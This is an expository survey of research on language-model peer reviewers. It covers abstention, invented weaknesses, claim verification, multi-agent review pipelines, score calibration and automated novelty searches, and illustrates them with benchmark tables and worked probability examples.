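Abstention is when a reviewer does not raise a criticism because it has no grounds for it. A reviewer can get this choice wrong by inventing a fault or by withholding a real one. It can easily avoid the first error by never objecting, or the second by objecting to everything.

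The right balance depends on what each error costs. Suppose an invented fault costs $c$, a withheld one costs $m$, and a criticism has probability $p$ of being right. Raising it has an expected cost of $(1-p)c$ and withholding it has an expected cost of $pm$, so the reviewer should raise it when

$$p > \frac{c}{c+m}$$

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing the fault would be nine times as bad as raising a false one, as it might be for a mistake that invalidates a drug trial, the threshold falls to 10%. The rule works only if the reviewer knows $p$, so an overconfident reviewer will speak too often even if it follows the rule exactly.

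### Asking about weaknesses that are not there

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ACTREVIEW*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to criticise papers and suggest revisions. They then tested whether this model and three others abstain when they should.

The test uses a list of 17 kinds of weakness, including missing baselines, unrealistic theoretical assumptions, overstated novelty and unclear writing. The researchers drew up the list from about 500 comments by human reviewers. A model receives a full paper and one kind of weakness, and must state what is wrong with the paper in that respect. The prompt tells it to output exactly "None" if the paper has no such weakness.

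In 1,000 of the test pairs, a human reviewer had raised that kind of weakness about that paper. To find pairs where the weakness was absent, Ma and colleagues started with kinds that no reviewer had raised about the paper, preferably from a broader category that had drawn no complaints. GPT-5.4 then read the full paper and classified the weakness as present, absent or uncertain. For some kinds, it also had to check whether the missing material mattered, since a paper that makes no claims about speed or scale does not need a runtime analysis. The researchers kept only the 360 pairs in which GPT-5.4 classified the weakness as absent.

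| Model | Answered when a reviewer had raised the weakness | Invented a weakness when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepReviewer-14B | 95.0% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.1% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.7% | 60.3% |
| ActReview, first training stage | 96.2% | 28.6% |
| ActReview, both stages | 95.4% | 21.7% |

All the models nearly always answered when a reviewer had raised the weakness, so none of them avoided inventing weaknesses simply by abstaining on everything. They differed widely in how often they abstained when the weakness was absent. For a yes-or-no signal, AUROC is the average of the answer rate when the weakness is present and the abstention rate when it is absent. It is 0.54 for DeepReviewer, an openly available model trained to write reviews, 0.65 for GPT-5.1 and 0.87 for the fully trained ActReview model. An editor therefore learns almost nothing about whether a paper has a weakness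 from the fact that DeepReviewer names it.

In one case, the researchers asked the ActReview model about missing runtime analysis in a paper that claimed an efficient algorithm. The paper reported its hardware and running times in an appendix, and the model correctly output "None". The model failed in another case, when they asked about formatting problems in a paper on reinforcement learning. It complained that a table lacked consistent axis labels, although tables do not normally have axes.

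### What training teaches a model about silence

Ma and colleagues built their training data from reviews of 15,819 conference papers and the authors' replies. Every example pairs a paper with a weakness that a reviewer raised, so the correct output is never "None". The first training stage makes the correct outputs more probable. Any probability that the model gives to "None" makes the correct output less probable, so the model can reduce its training error by never abstaining, even if the prompt permits abstaining. Ordinary reviews create the same problem, because reviewers rarely list the faults that a paper does not have.

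The second stage penalises ungrounded claims. The model writes eight responses to each prompt, and GPT-5.4 and some automatic checks score them against requirements written for that paper and weakness. A response that makes up content or addresses the wrong kind of weakness scores zero, however well written it is. Training then makes responses that score above the average of the eight more likely and those below it less likely. For example, if six responses score 0.8 and two ungrounded ones score 0, the average is 0.6, so the two become less likely. The model learns to base its claims on something in the paper, and it can still output "None" if it finds no basis for a claim.

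However, the penalty explains only a small part of ActReview's advantage over GPT-5.1. After the first stage, the model already abstained on 71.4% of the pairs where the weakness was absent, and the second stage raised this to 78.3%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the first stage helped because its example criticisms stay close to specific passages in the papers. Training on real criticisms therefore creates an incentive always to answer, but the trained model may still abstain. The comparison leaves out the base model, so it cannot show how often the model abstained before training.

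The penalty also gives the model no direct reason to abstain. Every paper in the second stage has the weakness in question, so answering "None" would meet few of the requirements and score little or nothing. An invented claim scores zero, which is hardly worse, so the penalty resembles the benchmark scoring that rewards guessing. Ma and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which "None" is the right answer, and these would remove the problem.

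After training, the model was still overconfident in another way. Ma and colleagues had two annotators examine reviews of 175 weaknesses in 50 papers from 2025 and 2026. The fully trained model presented one possible revision as strictly necessary in 17.1% of cases, an error they call "overstated necessity". The rate was 5.7% for GPT-5.1 and 10.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The training data may have encouraged this, because the advice in each example comes from what one group of authors did or promised in reply to a reviewer. The model was less likely than the other two to name a weakness that the paper did not support (2.9%, against 4.6% and 10.3%), so a model that rarely names unsupported weaknesses can still overstate the need for a particular fix.

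### How far to trust the screening

The result depends on whether the 360 weaknesses were really absent. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 29 pairs and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 27. Because the sample is small, the true rate of agreement could be from about 77% to 99%.

The effect of screening mistakes is easy to estimate. Suppose a share $e$ of the 360 pairs did have the weakness, and a model answered those at its usual rate $A$. Its observed rate of invention, $F_{\text{obs}}$, then mixes real inventions with justified criticisms, and the true rate is

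$$F = \frac{F_{\text{obs}} - eA}{1-e}$$

If $e$ is 7%, as the sample suggests, GPT-5.1's rate falls from 68.6% to 66% and the fully trained model's from 21.7% to 16%. If $e$ is 23%, GPT-5.1's rate is still 60%, but the trained model's is about zero. Screening mistakes therefore cannot explain GPT-5.1's poor result, though they could explain much of the trained model's remaining error.

Other features of the test probably make the models look better than they are. Ma and colleagues preferred weaknesses from categories that no reviewer had mentioned, which should be the easiest to rule out. They note that weaknesses closely related to a paper's real ones would be a harder test. GPT-5.4 also wrote the training examples and scored the responses in the second stage. The ActReview model may have learned GPT-5.4's standard for what counts as a weakness, which would give it an advantage when GPT-5.4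 labels weaknesses as absent.

### What the rates mean for one paper

An author who wanted a complete review could ask a model about all 17 kinds of weakness in turn. Suppose the paper has three of them. At the measured rates, GPT-5.1 would raise on average 3 × 0.981 = 2.9 true criticisms and 14 × 0.686 = 9.6 false ones, so only 23% of its criticisms would be true. The table gives the same calculation for the other models.

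| Model | True criticisms | False criticisms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReviewer-14B | 2.9 | 12.3 | 19% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.9 | 9.6 | 23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 8.4 | 26% |
| ActReview, first training stage | 2.9 | 4.0 | 42% |
| ActReview, both stages | 2.9 | 3.0 | 49% |

A program that always objected would be right 18% of the time (3 out of 17), and DeepReviewer does barely better. Even the best model's objections are wrong about half the time, although it invents a weakness in only about a fifth of the cases where there is none. This is because cases without a weakness far outnumber cases with one.

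The better the paper, the smaller the share of criticisms that are true. If a paper had only one of the 17 weaknesses, 8% of GPT-5.1's criticisms and 22% of the trained model's would be true. If it had eight, the shares would be 56% and 80%. Authors therefore cannot conclude from a long list of objections that their paper is bad. When models chose their own criticisms, experts found roughly 84% of them to be true. To reach that level on a paper with three weaknesses, the trained model would have to report a weakness in no more than about 4% of the cases where it was absent.

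These numbers depend on the measured rates carrying over to a full set of 17 questions about a new paper. Every answer about a real weakness is counted as a true criticism, but some of those answers may be wrong, because the test checked only that the model said something. GPT-5.1 is also an old model by now, and newer ones may abstain more often.

### Trading one error for the other

A change in the training reward can move a model from one error to the other. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find soundness problems in ICLR papers. Their reward combines precision and recall, as the PeerReview Bench score does, but a criticism counts towards precision only if it rests on correct premises and casts real doubt on a main claim. They then removed parts of the reward and retrained the model.

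| Reward | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 47.4% | 51.4% |
| Without credit for covering known criticisms | 65.0% | 10.3% |
| Without the check for correct premises | 13.1% | 53.0% |

When the model received no credit for coverage, it became more reliable but missed nine out of ten known problems. Removing the check for correct premises lowered precision by 34 points and raised recall by less than 2. The model made more false criticisms but almost no more true ones, so a reviewer can show some restraint and still find nearly as many real problems.

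Claude Opus 5 had a precision of 29.3% and a recall of 73.8% on the same papers. It found more of the known problems than the small model but also made more weak or unfounded criticisms. Its recall depends heavily on the grader. These figures come from GPT-5.4's grading, but when Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the reviews, Opus 5's recall was 54.2% and the small model's was 50.3%.

Models look much better when they choose which objections to raise. Zubeldia and colleagues found that, for most systems, less than 10% of objections to clean copies were clearly false, far below the 68.6% rate at which GPT-5.1 invented weaknesses in Ma and colleagues' abstention test. But the first figure is a share of the objections a system raised, and the second is a share of the absent weaknesses it was asked about. A system that chooses freely can also keep to its best-grounded objections, whereas asking it directly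 about a weakness encourages it to answer.

A reviewer can also have a low rate of false objections because it raises few objections at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a one-sentence prompt, had the lowest rate on the machine learning papers, at 3.5%, but it caught only 11.1% of the planted errors. More detailed instructions raised its detection rate to 51.1% but also its rate of false objections.

The two errors can fall together. With the detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 81.1% of the planted errors in these papers instead of 63.9%, and its false objections to the clean copies fell from 12 to 9. But the share of its objections that were false rose from 9% to 13%, because it raised far fewer objections overall. An editor who looked only at that percentage would think the instructions had made GPT-5.5 worse.

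A fair test needs to measure false alarms and missed mistakes separately. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes such a test for a program that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The researchers measured the program's precision by checking every issue it flagged in 60 papers, and its recall by using planted errors.

### Claims that the paper cannot settle

"None" means that the model found no weakness. An honest system also needs an answer for when it cannot tell either way. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) checks claims made in reviews. It splits a review into single claims, searches the paper for relevant passages and labels each claim "Supported", "Partially Supported", "Not Supported" or, when it cannot tell, "Not Determined". "Supported" means that the reviewer's claim is true of the paper. If a reviewer says that a paper has no ablation study (an experiment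 that removes one component at a time) and the paper contains one, the verdict is "Not Supported".

The researchers took 800 claims from human reviews of 84 ICLR and NeurIPS papers and labelled each claim twice, once using only the paper and once using only the discussion between authors and reviewers. Both times, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled every claim independently, and a person decided the cases where the models disagreed.

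| Verdict | Judged from the paper | Judged from the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 207 | 217 |
| Partially Supported | 93 | 310 |
| Not Supported | 141 | 189 |
| Not Determined | 359 | 84 |

The paper alone could not settle 359 of the 800 claims, or 45%. Some depend on outside knowledge, such as whether earlier work had already used the method. Others are too vague to check, or concern something the paper does not discuss. An automated reviewer that read only the paper and kept to claims it could verify there would have to leave out nearly half of the claims these human reviewers made.

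The discussion left only 84 claims open, but it may not have settled the other 716 correctly. Their labels record whether the authors accepted each claim, and authors have an interest in the outcome. Authors may also concede part of a criticism out of politeness, which could explain why "Partially Supported" is the most common label.

The two sets of labels match for only 175 claims, or 21.9%. Two unrelated sets with the same totals would match for about 20%. An editor who knows what the authors said about a claim can therefore infer almost nothing about what the paper shows, and vice versa. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues offer the 175 matching claims as a more reliable subset, but many of these matches may be coincidences.

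The accuracy of the figure of 359 is also unclear. Two human annotators labelled 300 of the claims, and the automated labels agreed with theirs 90.3% of the time. According to the main text, these 300 claims came from the discussion-based set. One caption says that the check covered the labels based on the paper, but only 13% of the checked labels are "Not Determined", which fits the discussion-based set much better. The labels based on the paper therefore seem to have had no comparable check.

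Models were poor at reproducing the verdicts based on the paper. With the full text, the best of five models, o4-mini, matched 44.2% of them, slightly fewer than the 44.9% that a program always answering "Not Determined" would match. When o4-mini read only passages selected by a search, it matched 51.4%. Accuracy somewhat understates the models' ability here, because the constant program never identifies a true or false claim. On F1 averaged over the four verdicts, o4-mini scored 0.45 with the search, while the constant program would score about 0.15. All five models were small or fairly old, so stronger ones might do considerably better.

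Models can also give "Not Determined" because their search failed. To test this, the researchers took 500 claims directly from the papers, so that "Supported" was always the right verdict. o4-mini got 90.4% of these right with the best search method and 98.8% when given the correct paragraph. The researchers also examined 150 errors by five models. In 36% of them, the search had missed the relevant passage, so the model was correct that the passages it had did not settle the claim. In another 55%, the model had the right passage but did not rate the claim as fully supported because some small detail was missing.

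An editor who sees "Not Determined" therefore cannot tell whether to search the paper again, consult other literature or ask the reviewer to be more specific.

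## How a review is split into separate judgements and put back together

A verdict on a single claim at least shows an editor which claim is in doubt. A rating for the whole paper does not. Suppose a reviewer gives a paper a 0.6 chance of being novel, a 0.9 chance of having sound methods and a 0.5 chance of having correct statistics. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27. Otherwise the three numbers fix only a range:

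$$\max(0,\; 0.6+0.9+0.5-2) = 0 \;\le\; P(\text{all three}) \;\le\; \min(0.6,\, 0.9,\, 0.5) = 0.5$$

Among 100 such papers, 40 are not novel, 10 have unsound methods and 50 have wrong statistics. If no paper has more than one of these faults, all 100 have exactly one. If the faults overlap as much as possible, they all fall on the same 50 papers and the other 50 have none.

A single confidence figure of 0.27 cannot show that the doubt is mainly about the statistics, because a reviewer who was about 65% sure of each of the three judgements would arrive at the same figure. The difference matters to an editor who can consult only one more expert. If the judgements are independent, a statistician who finds the analysis correct raises the chance from 0.27 to 0.54, while a specialist who confirms the methods raises it only to 0.30.

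Combining judgements can also magnify overconfidence. If a reviewer states 0.9 for each of three independent judgements whose true chance is 0.8, the probability that all three are correct comes out as 0.73 instead of 0.51, which is 22 percentage points too high, though each judgement was only 10 points too high.

### Specialist agents

Wu and colleagues group several systems under "task decomposition", which means giving parts of the review to separate models or stages. *MARG* (D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one, built from a version of GPT-4 that could read only about 8,000 tokens at a time. Worker agents each held one portion of the paper, a leader agent questioned them, and an expert agent had instructions for a special task. Three groups of these agents worked separately on experiments, clarity and impact. In the experiments group, the expert designed the experiments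 that the paper's claims would need, so the group could compare them with those the authors had run. Another group then checked each comment and could rewrite or delete it. The output was a list of the remaining comments, with no rating.

Nine researchers rated the comments without knowing which system had written them. MARG produced 3.7 good comments per paper, compared with 1.7 for a single agent with a very short prompt, but it also produced 8.1 bad ones. Six of the nine found its reviews far too long. The systems' comments were about equally accurate, so splitting the work mainly gave authors more comments specific to their paper.

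The gain from using several agents seems to have come from specialisation, since adding agents did not help by itself. When D'Arcy and colleagues gave a group of agents and a single agent nearly the same general prompt, the group made 8.5% of the comments found in human reviews and the single agent made 10.6%. Specialised groups made 15.8%.

Specific comments were also more often accurate. D'Arcy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may write more specifically when it is more confident, as people do. If so, the detail in a criticism is a rough signal of the model's confidence. But they also suggest that raters may see accurate comments as more specific.

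### Novelty check, review and verification

*DeepReview* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides a review into three stages that run in sequence. The first stage writes three questions about the submitted paper's originality, searches for related work and produces a novelty report. The second assesses the paper from several reviewers' perspectives, and the third checks the resulting comments against the paper. The output is a written assessment with scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, and an overall rating.

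To train their 14-billion-parameter model, Zhu and colleagues built 13,378 examples of this sequence from ICLR papers and their reviews. In the third stage of each example, a Gemini model had to find evidence in the paper for every comment and give the comment a confidence level. This is close to what an editor needs. The evaluation covers ratings, rankings, decisions and a model judge's preferences between reviews, but it does not compare the confidence levels with how often the comments were right. In Ma and colleagues' abstention test, the trained model usually invented a weakness where there was none, so training on verified examples did not teach it to abstain.

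Zhu and colleagues describe the final rating $a$ for a paper $q$ as an average over all possible intermediate results $z_1, z_2, z_3$:

$$p(a \mid q) \propto \int p(a \mid z_{1:3}, q) \prod_{t=1}^{3} p(z_t \mid z_{<t}, q)\, dz$$

In theory, doubt about novelty would spread the probability over several ratings, but one run of the model follows only one path. If the first stage has a 60% chance of calling a paper novel and does so, the later stages receive only the answer "novel". The 40% chance that it would have answered differently is lost, unless the report mentions it. An editor would have to run the whole sequence repeatedly to recover that information.

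The model's ratings matched human ratings slightly better when it completed all three stages than when it skipped the intermediate ones. The rank correlation was 0.355 with the full sequence and 0.326 without the intermediate stages, but the full sequence generated nearly five times as much text.

### Simulated rebuttal and severity

*DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) splits a review by criterion. One agent reads the paper and writes a list of questions suited to it, such as whether its improvements are statistically significant. A separate reviewer agent then looks for weaknesses under each question. An author agent replies to every weakness, judging whether it is fully valid, partly valid or invalid and how strong the evidence for it is. The reviewer and author agents can argue for up to three rounds. The system discards weaknesses with a low combined score, ranks the rest by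 severity and outputs the top few.

Twelve reviewer agents raised 36 weaknesses in a paper on language models for antibodies, and 14 were kept. One discarded criticism was that the authors had not tried other training objectives. The author agent pointed out that the paper justified its choice and tested it, and the criticism scored 0.32, below the threshold of 0.4. Across all the test papers, about 40% of weaknesses were kept.

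This score resembles a confidence rating for each criticism. Zou and colleagues chose the threshold using records of how authors revised their papers after review, and they call it "empirically calibrated". Choosing it this way makes it a sensible cutoff, but does not show that criticisms with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

The largest test of a split review took place at the AAAI conference in late 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-5 reviewed all 22,977 papers in under 24 hours, for less than $1 each. The model examined each paper in five stages, which covered its story (the problem, the claimed gap and whether the evidence fits), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code in the evaluations and correctness stages and search the web in the significance stage.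 It then merged the findings into a draft, criticised the draft and wrote a final review. The review had no scores or recommendation and appeared, clearly labelled, beside at least two human reviews.

Each stage received the results of all earlier stages, so the stages were not independent, and agreement between them is weak evidence that their judgements are correct. For example, if the story stage misstated the paper's main claim, that error would be in the input the significance stage used to judge the claim.

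Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The table shows the share of errors caught by a single prompt, by the stage responsible for each kind of error, and by the final review.

| Kind of error | Single prompt | Responsible stage | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35.3% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 52.0% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
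| Correctness | 61.1% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 26.0% | 53.2% | 44.8% |
| All | 42.9% | 61.4% | 63.9% |

Splitting the review clearly improved coverage, although the full system also did far more work per paper than the single prompt. Merging the judgements helped with most kinds of error, because one stage can catch what another missed, but it lost some findings about significance. The significance stage caught 82 of the 154 errors, while the final review mentioned only 69.

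Some of those omissions may have been good judgement. Two people checked seven of the planted significance errors and agreed that only three were worth raising in a review. The test also did not count false objections, so it is unknown whether the extra detections came with more of them.

The survey of authors and committee members drew 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and the rest about human ones. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points the respondent had not considered. Respondents were also more inclined to say that AI reviews overemphasised minor issues (by 0.38 points) and made technical errors (by 0.22). About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Only 14% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

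Respondents chose whether to take part and knew which reviews came from AI, so these figures measure opinion more than accuracy. In the written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgement of novelty, significance and impact. Respondents also complained about nitpicking and length. These complaints suggest that, without an overall score or ranking, readers had to work out for themselves which criticisms mattered.

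### Whether each question invites a complaint

One objection to splitting is that a model asked about 20 criteria will find 20 faults, and the instructions can encourage this. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) rebuilt DIAGPaper with a fixed list of 20 criteria and asked for one specific weakness under each. The prompt allowed empty fields if there was no valid weakness, but models often invent weaknesses even when they are allowed to answer "None".

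A later filter can remove some of the false criticisms, but the total number it removes does not show how well it works. Suppose a paper has real faults under five of 20 criteria, and the agents raise one weakness under each criterion. A filter that keeps 40% of the weaknesses leaves eight. If it keeps all five real faults, 63% of the remaining criticisms are true. If it chooses at random, it keeps on average two real faults and six false ones, so only 25% are true.

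DIAGPaper's filter, the author agent, does better than chance. Removing it lowered the system's F1 score against criticisms that area chairs had marked as valid from 50.2% to 45.2%. If the agent had been deleting criticisms at random, removing it should have raised the score, because random deletion loses real faults without making the list more precise.

The objection still applies, because the author agent checks only whether the paper supports a criticism. If a reviewer agent criticises a paper for covering text but not images, the criticism may be true and still be unreasonable. In a human evaluation, Zou and colleagues found that 71.4% of DIAGPaper's failures were plausible criticisms that went beyond what the paper had set out to do. The evaluation covered only 50 weaknesses from five systems, so the percentage is rough. But the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study also often complained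 about demands outside a paper's scope.

A system could avoid much of this problem by having the model output a probability for each criterion before any criticism. The model could then give "Statistics: 95% likely to be correct" as a complete answer, without inventing a criticism.

### Ways to put the parts back together

In the opening example, the average of the three probabilities is 0.67, the lowest is 0.5 and the product is 0.27. The product estimates the chance that the paper has none of the faults. The lowest probability marks the weakest part. The average is not the probability of anything, and strong methods can offset wrong statistics in it.

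DIAGPaper uses fixed weights to rank its criticisms:

$$s = 0.5 \cdot \text{impact} + 0.3 \cdot \text{validity} + 0.2 \cdot \text{evidence}$$

Impact measures how much more often a category of criticism appears in area chairs' summaries than in individual reviews, based on more than 15,000 papers. The value is set per category, so a trivial objection to the experiments gets the same impact as a fatal one. Suppose full validity and substantial evidence count as 1, and partial validity and moderate evidence as 0.5. A half-supported criticism in a category with impact 0.9 then scores 0.70, the same as a fully supported one in a category with impact 0.4. The impact term mattered little in practice, since removing it lowered the F1 score by only 0.35 points.

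In a direct test, adding up points for separate judgements produced ratings further from human ones than letting the model choose a rating. Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, had three models rate 1,500 ICLR papers with checklists drawn from human reviews. In one version, the model read the checklist and chose a rating. In the other, each good feature added a point, each bad one subtracted a point, and the researchers converted the total to a scale of 1 to 10. With the checklist from the best reviews, the typical error against human ratings (the root mean squared error) was 3.1 to 3.5 points when the models chose the rating and 4.3 to 4.6 when they added points. Adding points also did worse with the other checklists.

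Equal points poorly reflect how faults affect a paper. If a checklist has ten items of each kind and the conversion is even, a paper with every good feature and one fatal error scores 9.55 out of 10. The test compared only the sizes of the scores, so a different conversion might have reduced the errors of the added scores without changing any of the judgements. The result is therefore evidence against this scoring rule more than against separate judgements.

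Outside peer review, combining separate grades has worked well for ranking. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) had models grade search results for exactness, coverage, topicality and fit with the context, then combined the grades into one label. The resulting ranking of search systems correlated at 0.99 with the ranking based on human judgements. The models' labels were still higher than human ones, but by a similar amount for every system, so the ranking was not affected. A probability calculated from such labels would be too high.

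DeepReview and the AAAI system instead have a model read all the parts and write the final text. This model can let one fatal error outweigh five strengths, which fixed weights cannot do. It can also omit a finding without indicating that it has done so, as the AAAI results on significance show. An editor can check a formula directly but has to compare the drafts to see what a final model left out. MARG gives no total, which loses nothing but leaves all the weighing to the reader. A system could combine these methods by printing each judgement with its own probability and adding a summary underneath.

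### Halo effects between criteria

Separate scores are useful only if they reflect separate judgements. In a halo effect, a rater's impression of one quality influences the scores for others. Psychologists have documented this in human raters for more than a century. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used one request per criterion in its main tests, as earlier work recommends.

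The best measurements of the halo effect come from essay scoring. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 12 language models that scored essays on several criteria. A good writer tends to do well on all of them, so the scores should correlate to some extent even without a halo effect. After allowing for this, the study found that the remaining correlation averaged 0.26 across the models and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

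Human raters showed more halo on the same essays. On one set, the median model had a value of 0.19, while the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On another, the median model had 0.37 and the raters had 0.53 and 0.59. Language models therefore do mix criteria together, but apparently less than people do. We do not know whether this holds for scientific papers. A paper is harder to judge than a school essay, and a model that cannot assess the statistics may score them from its general impression of the paper.

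Scores in a review can be similar without a halo effect. Sharma and colleagues found that reviews written entirely by a language model gave high scores for soundness, presentation and contribution to papers of nearly every quality. The model may simply have been lenient on each criterion. Instructions can also link scores by making one flaw lower two of them. In one prompt, Qin and colleagues told the model to lower both soundness and the overall rating when a claim lacks support, and both presentation and soundness when implementation details are missing.

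Planting errors in papers could show whether there is a halo effect. If a version of a paper that differed only in using a wrong statistical test got a lower score for novelty, a halo effect would have to be the cause, because the paper's relation to earlier work would not have changed.

### Ratings that contradict the reasons

A review can list serious faults and still give a high rating. *Position: Peer Review Should Be Calibrated via LLM Scoring*, a position paper for ICML 2026, proposes a check for this. A language model converts the written strengths and weaknesses into an "anchor score", which the conference compares with the reviewer's rating. If the reviewer gives an 8 and the anchor score is 5, the conference asks the reviewer to explain or revise the rating. The proposal is meant for human reviews, and the paper applies the method to ICLR reviews from 2023 to 2025.

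"Calibrated" here means that similar reasons should lead to similar ratings, not that probabilities match outcomes. A reviewer who praises a flawed paper and gives it a 9 therefore passes the check. A large difference is not always a mistake, because a reviewer may rightly let one short objection outweigh a page of praise.

The anchor is also imprecise. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) had a language model infer scores from the text of human reviews. The inferred scores had correlations of 0.78 and 0.68 with the reviewers' actual scores at two venues. Squared, these correlations mean that the text, as the model read it, accounted for 61% and 47% of the variation in the actual scores. The rest comes from both real inconsistency in the reviews and the model's misreadings, so a conference that used such anchors would flag some coherent reviews.

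*Beyond Imitation* also compared the text and scores of a system called AI Reviewer with human scores. Depending on the venue, scores inferred from the system's text correlated with human scores at 0.33 to 0.54, and the scores it assigned directly correlated at 0.37 to 0.46. Its text therefore seems to carry about as much information about a paper's quality as its scores do.

Agreement between an automated reviewer's rating and its reasons is weak evidence that either is sound, because a model can fit one to the other. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) examines the effect of giving a model an accurate outside score before it writes. The study uses 98 research outputs in the allied health professions, each with reports by two to four specialists. It distinguishes cases where the model only copies the score from cases where its reasons also change. A system could make a similar comparison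 with its own output by generating the reasons in one run and the rating in another, without access to them.

### Whether splitting improves calibration

These studies measure coverage, agreement with human reviewers or how much people like the result, but none measures whether splitting a review improves its calibration. There is fairly good evidence that splitting improves coverage, but a system can find more faults without becoming better calibrated.

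The widest comparison of review systems, *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), has the same gap. It compared five systems with human reviewers on 600 papers from three machine learning conferences. A Gemini model broke each review into claims and classified them, and formulas turned the results into scores from 0 to 1. The depth score measures how well a review supports its judgements with evidence, and the novelty score measures how well its claims about novelty match earlier literature. The columns for flaws give the share of known flaws that the review mentions.

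| Reviewer | Depth | Novelty claims | Critical flaws | Minor flaws | Constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| CycleReviewer | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| DeepReview | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Reviewer2 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| SEA | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| TreeReview | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

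No system is best at everything. Reviewer2 mentions twice as many critical flaws as human reviewers but supports its judgements less well. Phan and colleagues recommend using Reviewer2 to look for flaws, DeepReview to draft feedback and SEA to check claims about novelty. This is sensible, but the scores are averages over many papers, so they can help an editor choose a system but not decide which of its criticisms to doubt.

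Phan and colleagues also found that human reviews of accepted and rejected papers received different scores on several measures, while the scores of automated reviews barely differed. They take this as the strongest evidence that automated reviewers lack human judgement, but that conclusion goes too far. Most of these scores measure the quality of the review, and a perfect reviewer would score well on both groups of papers by finding every flaw and giving good evidence. The human reviews also helped determine which papers the conferences accepted, which may partly explain why their scores differed.

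A direct test of calibration would give one model the same papers twice. It would first state a single probability that the paper has no serious fault in its methods or statistics, then state one probability for the methods and another for the statistics. Researchers would plant errors in the methods of some copies, the statistics of others, both or neither. They could then combine the two separate probabilities and compare the Brier score of the result with that of the single probability. They could also check whether planting an error lowered the probability for the part that contained it. Both versions should have the same computing budget, because extra work alone might improve the result. The multi-agent system MARG generated about 16 times as much text per paper as the simplest single agent.

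## Novelty: what a literature search can and cannot show

A careful enough reader can usually find a mistake in a paper's methods or statistics by reading the paper, but reading it cannot establish that its contribution is novel, meaning that nobody has published it before. A single earlier paper with the same contribution (a precedent) refutes a claim of novelty. A search that finds no precedent makes the claim more likely to be true but never certain, because a precedent may exist where the search did not look.

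How much more likely depends on how good the search is. Let $p$ be the chance that the paper is novel before anyone searches, and $r$ the chance that the search would find a precedent if one existed. If the search never reports a false precedent, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{novel} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-r)}$$

Suppose 50 of 100 papers are novel. With $r = 0.7$, the search finds precedents for 35 of the other 50 and misses 15. It finds nothing for 65 papers, of which 50 (77%) are novel. With $r = 0.3$, it misses 35, and only 59% of the papers for which it finds nothing are novel. The result is "nothing found" in both cases, so a reviewer that doesn't know $r$ can't tell how much confidence that result justifies. To raise the probability that a paper is novel from 50% to 95%, the search would have to find about 95% of precedents.

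A search finds a precedent only if the database contains it, the search ranks it high enough for the model to read it, and the model recognises it as the same contribution. If these have chances of 90%, 70% and 80%, $r$ is their product, about 0.50, and a paper that had a 50% chance of being novel before the search has a 67% chance after the search finds nothing. Most studies of automated novelty checks test only whether the model recognises a precedent it has been given.

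### How OpenNovelty searches

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenNovelty*, describe a system that shows the evidence for each of its verdicts. It works in four phases.

First, Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracts the paper's core task and up to three claimed contributions. For each of these, it writes a search query and two paraphrases of the query, in case earlier work used other terms. This gives 6 to 12 queries.

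The system then sends the queries to Wispaper, an academic search engine. It keeps only the results that the engine rates as perfect matches, and removes the paper under review and anything published after it. This leaves up to 50 papers on the core task and up to 10 for each contribution. For one paper on training AI agents, the filtering reduced 2,328 results to 73 papers.

In the third phase, the model sorts the core-task papers into a tree of topics, which shows where the new paper belongs. It also compares the full text of each contribution candidate with the new paper's claims and decides whether the candidate can refute them, cannot refute them, or whether this is unclear. To support a refutation, the model must quote matching passages from both papers, and a program checks that the passages exist. If they don't, the verdict changes to "cannot refute". Finally, a template turns the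 results into a report with citations.

An editor can check a refutation in minutes by reading the two quotations. "Cannot refute" is much harder to interpret, because it may mean that the earlier paper is clearly different or that the model noticed an overlap and misquoted it. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule because they consider a false accusation worse for authors than a missed precedent. The system can also discard precedents before comparing them. In the example above, it kept 30 of the 336 perfect matches from the contribution queries.

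Zhang and colleagues warn that "cannot refute" means only that the system found no conflicting work within its search scope. That scope excludes papers that Wispaper does not index, which may include very recent preprints and work in other languages. The system also ignores figures and handles equations unreliably, so it could miss a precedent for a mathematical result even when it has the text of both papers.

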